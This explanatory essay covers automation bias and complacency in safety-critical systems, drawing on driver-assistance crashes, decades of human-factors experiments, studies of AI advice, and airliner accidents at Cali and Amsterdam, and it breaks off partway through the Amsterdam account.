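# Automation bias in safety-critical software, and how it can favour companies over users

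## What automation bias is and who is affected by it

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output, or on the absence of an alert, instead of checking other available information. On the night of 24 February 2024, a driver in San Antonio, Texas, was letting a Ford Mustang Mach-E steer itself, hands-free, on an interstate at about 75 mph. He was glancing at its centre screen, probably for navigation directions. In the five seconds before the car hit a stationary Honda, he looked at the road three times, for no more than 0.4 seconds each time. The crash killed the Honda's driver. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, concluded in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) that his distraction stemmed from overreliance on the automation.

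Early research on automation bias dealt mostly with cockpits. The problem has since appeared wherever people supervise software that does most of a job, in cars, hospitals, control rooms and military command posts. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, note that in severe cases people favour the system's recommendation even when they have evidence against it. The stakes are highest with safety-critical software, meaning software whose failure can kill or injure people. Autopilots and the code that triggers a car's brakes are both safety-critical. A warning system that doesn't operate the controls can be too, once people rely on it to sound. People defer to spell-checkers in much the same way, although spell-checkers are not safety-critical.

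### Errors, complacency and trust

Automation bias causes errors of omission and errors of commission. An error of omission is a failure to act because the automation did not flag a problem. For example, a driver does not brake for a stopped lorry because no chime sounded, or a crew lets an airliner drift off course because the flight computer showed no alert. An error of commission is a wrong action taken because the automation recommended it. A pilot might shut down a healthy engine on a false fire warning, even though the temperature gauge beside the warning light reads normal, or a driver might follow the navigation system the wrong way down a one-way street despite the signs.

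In each of these examples, contrary information was available. A pilot who acts on a false warning with nothing to check it against has made a reasonable decision on bad data, and "bias" is the wrong word. Anyone attributing an accident to automation bias first has to ask what else the person could have seen or heard, which depends partly on the designers of the cockpit or dashboard.

Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its failure rate warrants, as when a pilot stops scanning the altimeter because the autopilot has held altitude on several hundred flights. If a system fails once in 10,000 hours, nobody can watch it constantly, and even a person who checks at sensible intervals will sometimes be looking elsewhere when it fails. A missed failure is therefore weak evidence of complacency by itself. Investigators also need to know how often the person checked and how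 often the risk warranted checking. A car at 75 mph covers about 110 feet every second, so the sensible interval is very short, which is why investigators pay close attention to where a driver was looking.

Over-reliance, which includes both automation bias and complacency, means depending on automation more than its reliability justifies. The field uses these terms loosely. The NTSB uses "overreliance" to describe people using a system without properly monitoring it, or in situations it was not designed for, and notes that others call this misuse or automation bias.

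Reliance is also distinct from trust, because reliance is a behaviour and trust is an attitude. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that people rely on systems for reasons other than trust, such as saving time or reducing their workload. A driver who doubts their car's lane-keeping system may still rely on it at the end of a long day.

Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable a system is in the situation at hand, so the right level of trust can change as the situation does. One example is adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the car in front. Ford designed the 2022 Mach-E's version so that above 65 mph it did not slow down for stationary vehicles that its sensors had never registered as moving, though below 65 mph it could. A driver therefore had reason to trust it less at 70 mph than at 60,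 even on the same road.

Experience does little to teach drivers how differently a driver-assistance system may handle common and rare situations. Someone who has used it for thousands of miles behind moving traffic has good evidence of how it handles moving traffic, but almost none of how it handles a car stopped in the lane at night. The NTSB observes that drivers learn from use which situations the system seems to handle, and may then disengage from driving in those situations. Its example is a straight road with sparse traffic.

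People also make the opposite mistake and ignore a good aid, which researchers call under-use or disuse. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of work on collaboration between people and AI, uses the term "algorithm aversion" when a person rejects a correct prediction from a system that outperforms them. For example, a crew might dismiss a genuine terrain warning because the last five were false. False alarms are often the cause of under-use, according to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on how AI models use security software. Overconfidence in one's own ability can also cause it.

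Designers have to weigh over-reliance against under-use. A sensitive alarm catches more hazards but also gives more false alarms, which lead people to ignore it or switch it off. A less sensitive alarm annoys people less but misses some real hazards. Ford gave the NTSB a reason of this kind for the 65 mph limit. It said that its sensors are more likely to mistake a sign or an overpass for a stopped vehicle at long range, and that sudden braking without cause affects the traffic around the car. Anyone who accuses a company of making an alarm less sensitive for commercial convenience has to take this trade-off into account.

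### From operating to supervising

People who drive or fly by hand continually act on what they see and then see the result. Acting helps them stay attentive, because a lapse shows within seconds when the car drifts or the aircraft's nose drops. Once automation handles steering and speed, their job is mostly to watch for a rare failure and take over in time, a role the NTSB calls "automation monitor". This is lighter work, but it adds a judgement that manual driving never required. The driver has to notice a stopped car and also work out whether the system has detected it.

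Pilots are qualified on the aircraft type, take regular simulator checks and usually fly with a colleague. At cruising altitude they often have minutes to sort out a fault, whereas drivers have seconds, and nobody tests drivers on their driver-assistance system. Kahn and colleagues describe people who get driver assistance only because it came with a new car, or through a software update with written notes, and who then learn what it can do by using it.

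### The levels of driving automation

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, uses the same scale.

| Level | What the system does when engaged | Who must watch the road |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or momentary help, such as emergency braking | Driver |
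| 1 | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Driver |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed together | Driver |
| 3 | Does all the driving in limited conditions, and requests a takeover when it cannot continue | System, with the driver ready to respond to a request |
| 4 | Does all the driving in limited conditions, with no need for a takeover | System |
| 5 | Does all the driving wherever a person could drive | System |

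The line between Levels 2 and 3 matters most here because responsibility for watching the road passes from the driver to the system at Level 3. At Level 2, or partial driving automation, SAE still considers the person in the driver's seat to be driving, "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering" (quoted by Kahn and colleagues). At Level 3, the driver may look away while the system is engaged but must respond when it requests a takeover.

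The two can feel much alike to the driver. In both, the car keeps its lane and its distance from the car ahead, and the driver's hands may be in their lap. A hands-free system can still require the driver to watch the road, as did BlueCruise, the Level 2 Ford system in the San Antonio crash.

Level 2 and Level 3 systems differ most when something goes wrong. A Level 3 system should recognise that it has reached its limits and alert the driver. A Level 2 system is not expected to do this, and the SAE standard describes it as "capable of only limited" detection of objects and events. A Level 2 car can therefore run into an obstacle without warning the driver and still have performed within its classification. After the NTSB published its findings, Ford noted that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to a CNN report published by the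 Texas broadcaster KVIA. This is compatible with the NTSB's criticism, which concerned how Ford had designed the system and put its parts together.

People also tend to read too much into the levels, which only describe how roles are divided between person and machine. The maker assigns the level according to the role it intends the driver to play. A car could handle nearly every mile without help and still be Level 2 because its maker requires the driver to supervise. The level does not determine who is legally liable after a crash.

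### The parties, and what the maker controls

The maker designs and sells the system, and the user supervises the automation. In aviation, and in the test fleets of companies developing driverless cars, there is also an operating company between the two, which employs the pilot or test driver, writes the procedures and runs the training. People who buy a private car have no such company to support them. Bystanders, such as pedestrians and the people in other cars, bear risk without having agreed to it, and airline passengers have hardly more say over the software in the cockpit.

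Three kinds of public body become involved after a crash, or should have been involved before it. Accident investigators, such as the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), issue a finding of probable cause, which formally states why the crash happened but does not decide legal liability. Regulators set standards and can act against unsafe designs. In the United States, these are the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) for cars and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for aircraft. Courts decide who pays and, in criminal cases, who is guilty.

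These roles overlap, which affects what anyone can find out. The NTSB named the San Antonio police and Ford as parties to its investigation. It needed Ford because only the company and its supplier could read the modules that held much of the evidence. The NTSB wrote that without that help, neither its own staff nor the local police could even have established that the hands-free mode was on.

Users' accounts of crashes also need checking. *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Condon, 2026) describes a Tesla that ran into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on. Investigators found that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator to the floor, so the crash is poor evidence of over-reliance on the software.

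Organisations can over-rely on software too. Kahn and colleagues describe how the UK Post Office trusted a faulty accounting system, which led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, the people who ran its branches. The software was not safety-critical in the usual sense, but its users still took the blame for its errors.

Kahn and colleagues sort the influences on automation bias into those that come from the user, from the technical design and from the organisation. The maker has little say over a driver's temperament. It does control the following:

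- **The name.** Tesla originally sold its driver assistance software as Full Self-Driving. Regulators and car experts complained that the name misled people, and the product is now Full Self-Driving (Supervised), as Condon reported.
- **The interface.** BlueCruise has a hands-free mode and a hands-required mode, and moves from the first to the second if the driver accelerates past 80 mph. The driver learns which one is active from an icon on the instrument panel.
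- **The warnings.** The maker sets what triggers an alert, how soon it comes and whether the driver sees, hears or feels it.
- **The training material.** For most drivers this is the owner's manual. Ford's told drivers to keep their eyes on the road at all times, but did not specifically state that adaptive cruise control would not slow for stationary vehicles above 65 mph.
- **The monitoring of the user.** A driver monitoring system judges whether the driver is attentive, from eye movements or from pressure on the steering wheel, and gives warnings if not. The maker decides how much inattention it tolerates.

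The maker also decides where the system will run and how fast. The NTSB praised Ford for limiting hands-free driving to certain mapped highways, but called the speeds of up to 113 mph that Ford permitted in the hands-required mode "clearly excessive".

The effect of such choices on drivers' beliefs is hard to isolate. The NTSB cites a survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, of people who owned SAE Level 2 cars from three manufacturers. Between 12 and 52 per cent of owners, depending on the manufacturer, were comfortable treating their system as fully self-driving. Some of that gap may reflect who buys each brand, since people who want a self-driving car will probably choose the brand that seems to offer one.

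### Gain, cost and blame

When over-reliance causes harm, the maker can still benefit while the user suffers the harm and takes the blame. Ford's hands-free BlueCruise requires a subscription, and drivers must agree to share data with Ford before they first activate it, although they can withdraw later without losing the function. The user doesn't always suffer the most harm. In the San Antonio crash, the Ford driver had minor injuries and the person who died was in the other car. Kahn and colleagues write that the driver is often considered responsible in the United States, but that blame often falls on the software when vehicles are autonomous. Who benefits, who is harmed and who is blamed may well differ between an airline captain and the owner of a family car.

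*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* notes that users typically drift into over-reliance without intending to offload responsibility. A company can likewise encourage over-reliance without anyone there wanting drivers to stop watching the road. An engineer might lengthen the interval before an alert because customers complain of nagging, and a marketing department might pick the name that tests best, both for decent reasons and without thinking about crashes. If the crashes that follow cost the company little, it has little financial reason to revisit those decisions.

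## From 1948: experiments on how people monitor automation

### Watching for rare signals

During the Second World War, British aircrew on patrol over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for blips from German submarines. The observers were well trained and had every reason to concentrate, yet they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. In his "clock test", published in 1948, participants watched a pointer move round a dial in regular steps and had to report when it occasionally jumped a double step.

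Their accuracy fell by about 10 per cent after half an hour, then declined more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a US National Academies chapter on this research. Later experiments confirmed the pattern, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. At least half of the decline usually comes within the first 15 minutes. Mackworth also found that people did better with rest breaks, feedback and shorter spells of work.

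People can miss a signal while still paying attention. Signal detection theory distinguishes between people's ability to tell a signal from the background and the amount of evidence they want before they report one. In many vigilance experiments, that ability held steady while people became more reluctant to report anything. *Vigilance and Target Detection* suggests this may happen because participants learn how rare the signals are and adjust their expectations. That would be sensible, and researchers later argued over whether complacency is sensible in the same way.

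Mackworth's participants had to detect the signals themselves. An automated system detects signals for people and is nearly always right, but they still have to catch what it misses.

### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why monitoring automation is a bad job to give a person. Her five-page paper was mainly about industrial plants, but it included some examples from flight decks.

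She starts with designers who consider the operator unreliable and so automate as much as they can. Designers also make mistakes, which can be a major source of operating problems. They also leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator ends up watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

Taking over requires skills that the operator no longer practises. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes the output swing around the target. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator responding to an alarm has no time for that. Something has usually gone wrong by the time an operator takes over, so the task requires more skill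 than on an ordinary day. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her time depended on skills their operators had learned under manual control and that the next generation would lack.

Bainbridge also held, citing Mackworth, that even a highly motivated person can watch a display effectively for only about half an hour if very little happens on it. Designers therefore add an alarm, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Some plants made operators keep a written log, which does not help much because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

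A plant installs a computer because it makes certain decisions faster or better than the operator, so even a fully attentive operator cannot check those decisions as they happen and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Automation may also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously".

She thought the right remedy depended on how fast a failure develops. If a process can safely run on for several minutes, a person has time to work out what is happening. If a failure develops within seconds, the automatic response has to be reliable, whatever it costs. She wrote that the process should not be built if a reliable response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. Her example of a fast process was a nuclear reactor, which she contrasted with an aircraft. By this test, a car approaching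 a stopped vehicle at 75 mph is more like the reactor.

Bainbridge also concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on operator training, because their operators get the least practice. This is a problem for buyers who want automation to reduce what they spend on operators.

Her paper drew on other people's studies and reported no new experiment. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) returns to her argument and criticises the discipline that developed around it. It argues that specialists tend to treat variation in human performance as a liability, even though few of their own solutions would work without it. If that is right, accident figures understate operators' contribution, because they omit the failures that operators caught.

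### Experiments with automation that fails

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported what they called the first empirical evidence that complacency affects performance. In their study, 40 people flew a simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. Participants tracked a target by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to step in when it missed one. The share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

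After about 20 minutes, people whose automation performed at a constant level were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people whose automation kept changing. Some of the constant automation performed poorly throughout, so a good record cannot fully explain this. Predictability seems to matter. Car buyers presumably want a car to behave the same way every day, which is the condition in which people monitored worst.

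When participants only had to monitor, they detected failures very efficiently, and the pattern of reliability made no difference. They missed failures when other tasks competed for their attention. Mackworth's participants had only one task and still got worse over two hours, so prolonged watching and competing tasks are probably separate causes of missed failures. A driver who glances at a navigation screen on a long motorway journey is exposed to both.

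In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested 25 airline pilots in a flight simulator. An automated message reported an engine fire, although the other engine indications were normal. The vast majority of the pilots shut the engine down, and many later remembered seeing other signs of fire that the simulator had never shown. Investigators who rely on a crew's memory after an accident may therefore overestimate how much the crew checked.

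The pilot study could not show how people would have done without the automation. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment that made this comparison, and Skitka describes it in detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button when they passed points on a map, and responded when any of four gauges went into the red. Half the students had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do.

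Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Skitka told the students that the aid could make both kinds of mistake, but that the gauges and the map were always right.

The students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not announce (41 per cent), compared with 0.18 (3 per cent) for those without it. These were errors of omission. The aided students also made errors of commission by following an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although a glance at the map or gauges would have shown that each was wrong. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

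The students did this even though they underestimated the aid, putting its reliability at about 82 per cent on average when it was really 94 per cent. People can therefore over-rely on a system without overrating it. Students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds, though this correlation cannot show whether the feeling or the errors came first.

The aided group still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84. It gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 ordinary events, and about six fewer on the 12 events where the aid was wrong. The aid is worth having if all errors are equally serious, but it does net harm if the errors it causes are more than about 1.8 times as serious as the errors it prevents. A company could truthfully advertise better overall performance for an aid that made people miss events they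 almost never missed without it.

### Attention and the degree of automation

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed the research on complacency and automation bias and argued that both depend largely on attention. People have limited attention and usually have several tasks to do. When automation handles one task well, they shift their attention to the others. Nothing bad happens, so they check the automation a little less. If they then notice a failure, they go back to checking it for a while.

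On this account, an error of omission happens when the automation misses something while the person is attending to something else. An error of commission happens when the person takes the automation's advice as a reason to stop looking for other information. A person can also look at the right instrument without taking in what it shows. Parasuraman and Manzey found these effects in both experts and novices, and in both teams and individuals, and simple practice did not eliminate them.

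Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, combined the results of 18 experiments to study what happens as automation takes over more of a task. With more automation, people performed better and had less work to do while the automation functioned, but they performed worse when it failed and had a poorer grasp of the situation. These harms were most likely once automation went beyond helping people to analyse information and began to select actions for them.

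A collision warning leaves the driver to decide what to do, whereas a system that steers and brakes makes that decision itself. Buyers see the benefits of this on every journey, including the test drive, but they see the drawbacks only when something fails, which most of them will never experience.

The automation in these experiments fails far more often than a product on sale could. Skitka's aid, for example, was wrong on 12 events out of 100. The experiments' rates of over-reliance therefore cannot be applied to cars or aircraft, and researchers have since measured drivers' glances on real roads. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Real products are more consistent than laboratory ones, so the experiments may understate the problem.

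### Is it really a bias?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised the main objection in *Attention and Complacency* (2000): even an ideal monitor misses some failures. A person watching several instruments does best to check each one as often as its failure rate and importance warrant, which for a very reliable instrument is only occasionally.

Counting missed failures, as Parasuraman and colleagues did, therefore cannot show complacency. A researcher would have to compare how often participants checked the automation with how often an ideal monitor would have. Participants in the 1993 experiment also had tracking and fuel tasks that needed constant action, and perhaps they were right to concentrate on those. Unless the experimenter tells people how much a missed malfunction matters compared with poor tracking, there is no correct division of attention to judge them against.

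In *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004), Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued that people mistake the label "complacency" for an explanation. An investigator finds that a crew did not check an instrument, calls this complacency, and then gives complacency as the reason the crew did not check. The reasoning is circular, and no evidence could prove it wrong. The label also fits almost any accident once everyone knows which instrument mattered.

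The label can also do practical harm. An investigator who accepts "the crew became complacent" as an explanation has little reason to ask why the display was hard to read or why the crew had so much else to do. Such a finding suits the system's maker because it attributes the problem to the user.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008) replied in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation* that researchers had measured these concepts in many experiments through behaviour, physiology and people's own ratings, separately from how well people performed. A concept that can be measured apart from the outcome is not circular, and it can yield predictions that might fail. For example, if competition for attention causes people to miss failures, they should miss fewer when they have only one task, and in the 1993 experiment they did.

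In the same year, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey's *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* came closer to meeting Moray and Inagaki's demand. Its 24 participants ran a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. The researchers recorded how much information participants looked up to verify each diagnosis, and found that it was too little. Participants who accepted a false diagnosis tended to be among those who checked least. Moray and Inagaki could still object that full verification is not always the best use of someone's time.

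Skitka's results are harder to square with the objection that people sensibly shift their attention when they have an automated aid. If the aided students had moved their attention from the gauges to the joystick, they should have tracked the target better than the unaided students, but the difference was not significant. They also reported as much effort and difficulty as the unaided students. Any attention they withdrew from the gauges seems to have helped them little with tracking, the task that needed it most. The objection is strongest against diagnoses of complacency based on a single accident, and weaker against experiments that compare two groups on the same events.

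### A worked example of when to check

Moray and Inagaki argue, in effect, that checking is worthwhile when the probability of a failure, multiplied by the cost of missing it, is greater than the cost of the check. The result depends on whose costs are counted, as the following hypothetical example with invented figures shows.

Suppose a car with partial driving automation makes a dangerous mistake, without warning, once in every 100,000 hours. A driver who watches the road closely always catches the mistake, and one who does not watch always crashes. Watching closely is tiring, and the driver would pay $5 to avoid an hour of it. On average, a crash costs the driver $300,000 and other people $700,000.

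An hour without watching then costs the driver an expected $3 ($300,000 divided by 100,000). This is less than the $5 of effort saved, so a purely self-interested driver will not watch. When other people's losses are included, the expected loss rises to $10 an hour, which makes watching worthwhile.

Suppose there are a million of these cars, each using the system for 200 hours a year. The table shows what happens at three levels of reliability.

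| | One failure in 50,000 hours | One failure in 100,000 hours | One failure in 1,000,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's expected loss per unwatched hour | $6 | $3 | $0.30 |
| Everyone's expected loss per unwatched hour | $20 | $10 | $1 |
| Best choice for the driver alone | Watch | Don't watch | Don't watch |
| Best choice counting everyone | Watch | Watch | Don't watch |
| Crashes a year across the fleet | 0 | 2,000 | 200 |

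When the system improves from one failure in 50,000 hours to one in 100,000, crashes rise from none to 2,000 a year, because the improvement makes it rational for drivers to stop watching. At one failure in a million hours, close watching is not worth the effort even when everyone's losses are counted. Moray and Inagaki's argument then applies in full, although there are still 200 crashes a year. With these figures, the driver's and the public's interests conflict when the failure rate is between one in 60,000 hours and one in 200,000.

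The conflict arises because most of the harm from a crash falls on other people. Fleet size does not create it, since a million cars multiply the effort saved as well as the crashes, but it does affect who can see the danger. At one failure in 100,000 hours, a single driver would meet a failure about once in 500 years, while a maker with data from all million cars would see about 38 crashes a week.

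Real drivers do not make this calculation, and Mackworth's results suggest that none of them could watch perfectly for long. The maker, unlike the driver, can reduce the failure rate, make watching less tiring, or make it harder to stay inattentive.

### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Several newer experiments on AI advice measure both over-reliance and algorithm aversion, the rejection of good advice from software. Earlier work had found that people turn against an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it outperforms humans overall. Algorithm aversion can be as dangerous as over-reliance. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output.

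Their own experiment compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age from nine countries who had attended university. Participants had seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The analysis of over-reliance used the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the AI's advice.

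The public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0 per cent of these trials, and the cadets in 3.9 per cent. When the analysis included only trials in which the AI was wrong, and adjusted for differences such as age and skill at the task, the estimates were 18.2 and 8.3 per cent. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, but this made almost no difference to the public. The cadets' trust therefore seems better calibrated.

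Military training may not have produced the difference. People were not randomly assigned to West Point, and the public took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets. Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. Kahn and colleagues count these rejections as algorithm aversion, but acknowledge that some participants may simply have been confident in their first answer.

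Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people online to check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from companies' greenhouse gas tables. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves so they could control the errors. Some participants only had to mark a figure as incorrect, while others also had to enter the right one.

People who had to enter a correction accepted more of the wrong figures. They also rejected fewer of the right ones, so their overall accuracy did not suffer (68 per cent against 66). By making disagreement more work, a designer can reduce wrong rejections but increase wrong acceptances. This may not matter much when checking a table, but it matters a great deal when rejecting a correct output wastes a few seconds and accepting a wrong one can kill someone.

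Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age or other demographic factors. Sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. The type of error made an even larger difference. Participants caught 82 per cent of wrong digits, but only 31 per cent of errors that required an understanding of the accounting rules to spot. Every participant saw the supposed AI output, so the experiment cannot show how many of these errors people would have made without it.

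Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, then repeated this at least two weeks later with predictions from a working AI system. They had a ten-second countdown for half of the images.

On average, the AI brought the experts' estimates closer to the truth. But more estimates moved to the wrong side of 25 per cent, the minimum for a type of DNA test, than to the right side. Out of 560 assessments with the AI, the experts moved from the right side to the wrong side on its advice 38 times (7 per cent), and from the wrong side to the right side 29 times. Estimates can therefore improve on average but get worse at the point where a doctor has to make a decision. Some of the changes may have been ordinary inconsistency,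 however, since no group repeated the task without the AI.

Time pressure made harmful changes worse, with an average error of about 28 percentage points instead of 19, but did not make them more frequent. More experienced experts relied on the AI less. Percentages can't be compared across these experiments because each team counted over-reliance differently.

### What reduces over-reliance

Skitka tested several remedies in a second experiment, with 144 students who worked alone or in pairs. Some learned that they could verify the aid's instructions, and others that they must. A third group learned about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. The third group followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 in the group with ordinary training. Telling people that they must verify made no reliable difference. Adding the word "Verify" to every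 instruction on the screen did not help, and neither did a second crew member.

None of these measures reduced errors of omission. A likely reason is that people get no prompt to remember their training when the aid is silent, as they do when it gives an instruction. An owner's manual that tells drivers to watch the road at all times resembles the "must verify" training, which achieved little even though the students had heard it minutes earlier.

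Experiencing automation failures improves people's monitoring more than instruction does. In the process-plant experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, participants who had met failures of the aid during training checked it more thoroughly afterwards, though still not always enough. Airlines can stage failures in a simulator, but buyers of cars with partial driving automation usually have no safe way to experience one before using the system on the road.

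The evidence on accountability is mixed. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues told some of their 25 pilots that they would be accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they already felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), students made fewer errors when they were held accountable for their accuracy or their overall performance. Money had no consistent effect in the experiment by Beck and colleagues, though the bonus was only £0.75 and went to the top tenth of participants. These results give little support to the idea that drivers will pay attention because the law holds them responsible, and drivers already have a strong reason to avoid a crash.

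Another approach is to make people reach their own judgement before they see the advice. The West Point cadets and the pathology experts all did this, so neither study can show whether it helped. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested it with 199 participants in *To Trust or to Think*. They compared ordinary AI advice and explanations with designs that made people think first, for example by asking for their own answer or making them wait. These designs reduced over-reliance but did not eliminate it.

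The method suits a pathologist better than a driver, who has no time to give an answer and then compare it with the car's. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a company that chooses its design by customer satisfaction will tend to reject the most effective ones.

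## 1995 to 2013: airliner accidents in which crews relied on automation

The crew of a modern airliner supervises three main automatic systems. A flight management computer stores the route and a database of navigation points, an autopilot steers, and an autothrottle sets the engine power. Each works in several modes, and a short label on the pilots' displays shows the active mode. In accidents near Cali, Amsterdam and San Francisco, crews expected one of these systems to do something it was not doing. On Air France 447, the automation switched itself off and the crew had to fly by hand.

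### American Airlines 965, Cali, 1995

American Airlines Flight 965 was running almost two hours late on the night of 20 December 1995 when a controller at Cali, Colombia, offered the pilots a quicker approach to a different runway. They accepted, which left them little time to descend and study the new chart. The chart used the letter R for Rozo, a radio beacon near the runway. One of the pilots entered R in the flight management computer, chose a beacon from the list that appeared, and told the aircraft to fly straight to it. That beacon was Romeo, in Bogotá, about 130 miles away. The Boeing 757 turned left and flew east towards mountains for about a minute while still descending.

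Aeronautica Civil's *Cali Accident Report* (1996), the official Colombian account, traces the mix-up to the database. The Colombian government had given the Romeo and Rozo beacons the same identifier, R, but the database could not hold duplicates. Jeppesen Sanderson, which supplied the charts and the database, assigned R to Romeo because it was near Bogotá, the larger city, and stored Rozo under its full name, ROZO. The computer listed beacons by distance, so a pilot would naturally assume the first R on the list was the nearest, but typing R could not bring up Rozo, which was nearer than Romeo.

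Before a pilot confirmed the change, the map display would have shown a dashed line pointing off the screen to the east-northeast. The flight plan also warned of critical terrain during the descent. The pilots changed course through the computer without verifying the coordinates or getting each other's agreement, both of which American's procedures required.

Both pilots soon realised that something was wrong, and the first officer asked where they were heading. They kept consulting the computer instead of returning to charts and basic radio navigation. The captain was searching for the Tulua beacon, which was already behind them. It was hard to find on the display because the computer removed intermediate points whenever a pilot ordered a direct course. The crew then turned back towards the runway, but there was a mountain in between. The ground proximity warning sounded about 13 seconds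 before the cockpit recording ended. The first officer applied full power and pulled up, but the speedbrakes, panels on the wings that help an aircraft descend, were still out. The crash killed 159 of the 163 people on board.

Aeronautica Civil listed four probable causes, all concerning the crew, and four contributing factors, two of which concerned the computer. It had dropped points from the display and used names that differed from those on the charts. The investigators thought American's training was good. The airline had taught its pilots about a similar crash near Kathmandu in 1992, and the Cali pilots had probably attended that training. But the investigators concluded that telling crews about the hazards of over-reliance was not enough. The results of Skitka's "must verify" training support that conclusion.

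American and its insurers paid about $300 million to victims and their families, and American wanted Jeppesen and Honeywell, which made the computer, to pay part of the bill. A US judge had ruled that the crew was guilty of wilful misconduct, but an appeals court held that a jury should decide who was at fault, according to CBS News' *Cali Crash Case Overturned*. American accepted that its crew's mistakes were the main cause, but alleged that the suppliers had knowingly left the defect uncorrected for years without announcing it, as Flight International reported. The suppliers' lawyers argued that pilots could have called up the beacon properly and that the crew was in error. In 2000 a Miami jury found American 75 per cent responsible, Jeppesen 17 per cent and Honeywell 8 per cent, according to CBS News' *Jury*.

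The jury decided that the suppliers had provided a defective product, although the official investigation had treated the database as only a contributing factor. A quarter of $300 million would be $75 million, but the court still had to hold hearings on the amount. Unlike most individual users of a product, American had both a strong financial reason to pursue the suppliers and the means to do it.

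### Turkish Airlines 1951, Amsterdam, 2009

On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 stalled and crashed about 1.5 km short of a runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, killing nine of the 135 people on board. The aircraft had two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground. During the approach, the left one read minus 8 feet without registering a fault. The autothrottle used the left altimeter's reading, so it entered the mode meant for the last moments before touchdown and reduced both engines to idle. The right-hand autopilot, which was receiving the correct height, kept raising the nose to hold the aircraft on its path as the speed fell.

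The crew had noticed the false reading. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker concluded, according to a 2020 New York Times investigation, that the pilots would have thought it harmless because the right-hand systems were flying the aircraft. They could not have known that the autothrottle still relied on the left altimeter, because Boeing's manual for pilots did not explain this. The Dutch Safety Board, in *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010), agreed that the crew could not have known how the fault would affect the autothrottle.

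However, they could have seen that they were losing speed. Their displays showed that the autothrottle was in RETARD mode. At 750 feet the speed dropped below the 144 knots they had selected, and at 126 knots the frame of the airspeed indicator began to flash. Nobody reacted until the control columns shook at 460 feet to warn of an approaching stall.

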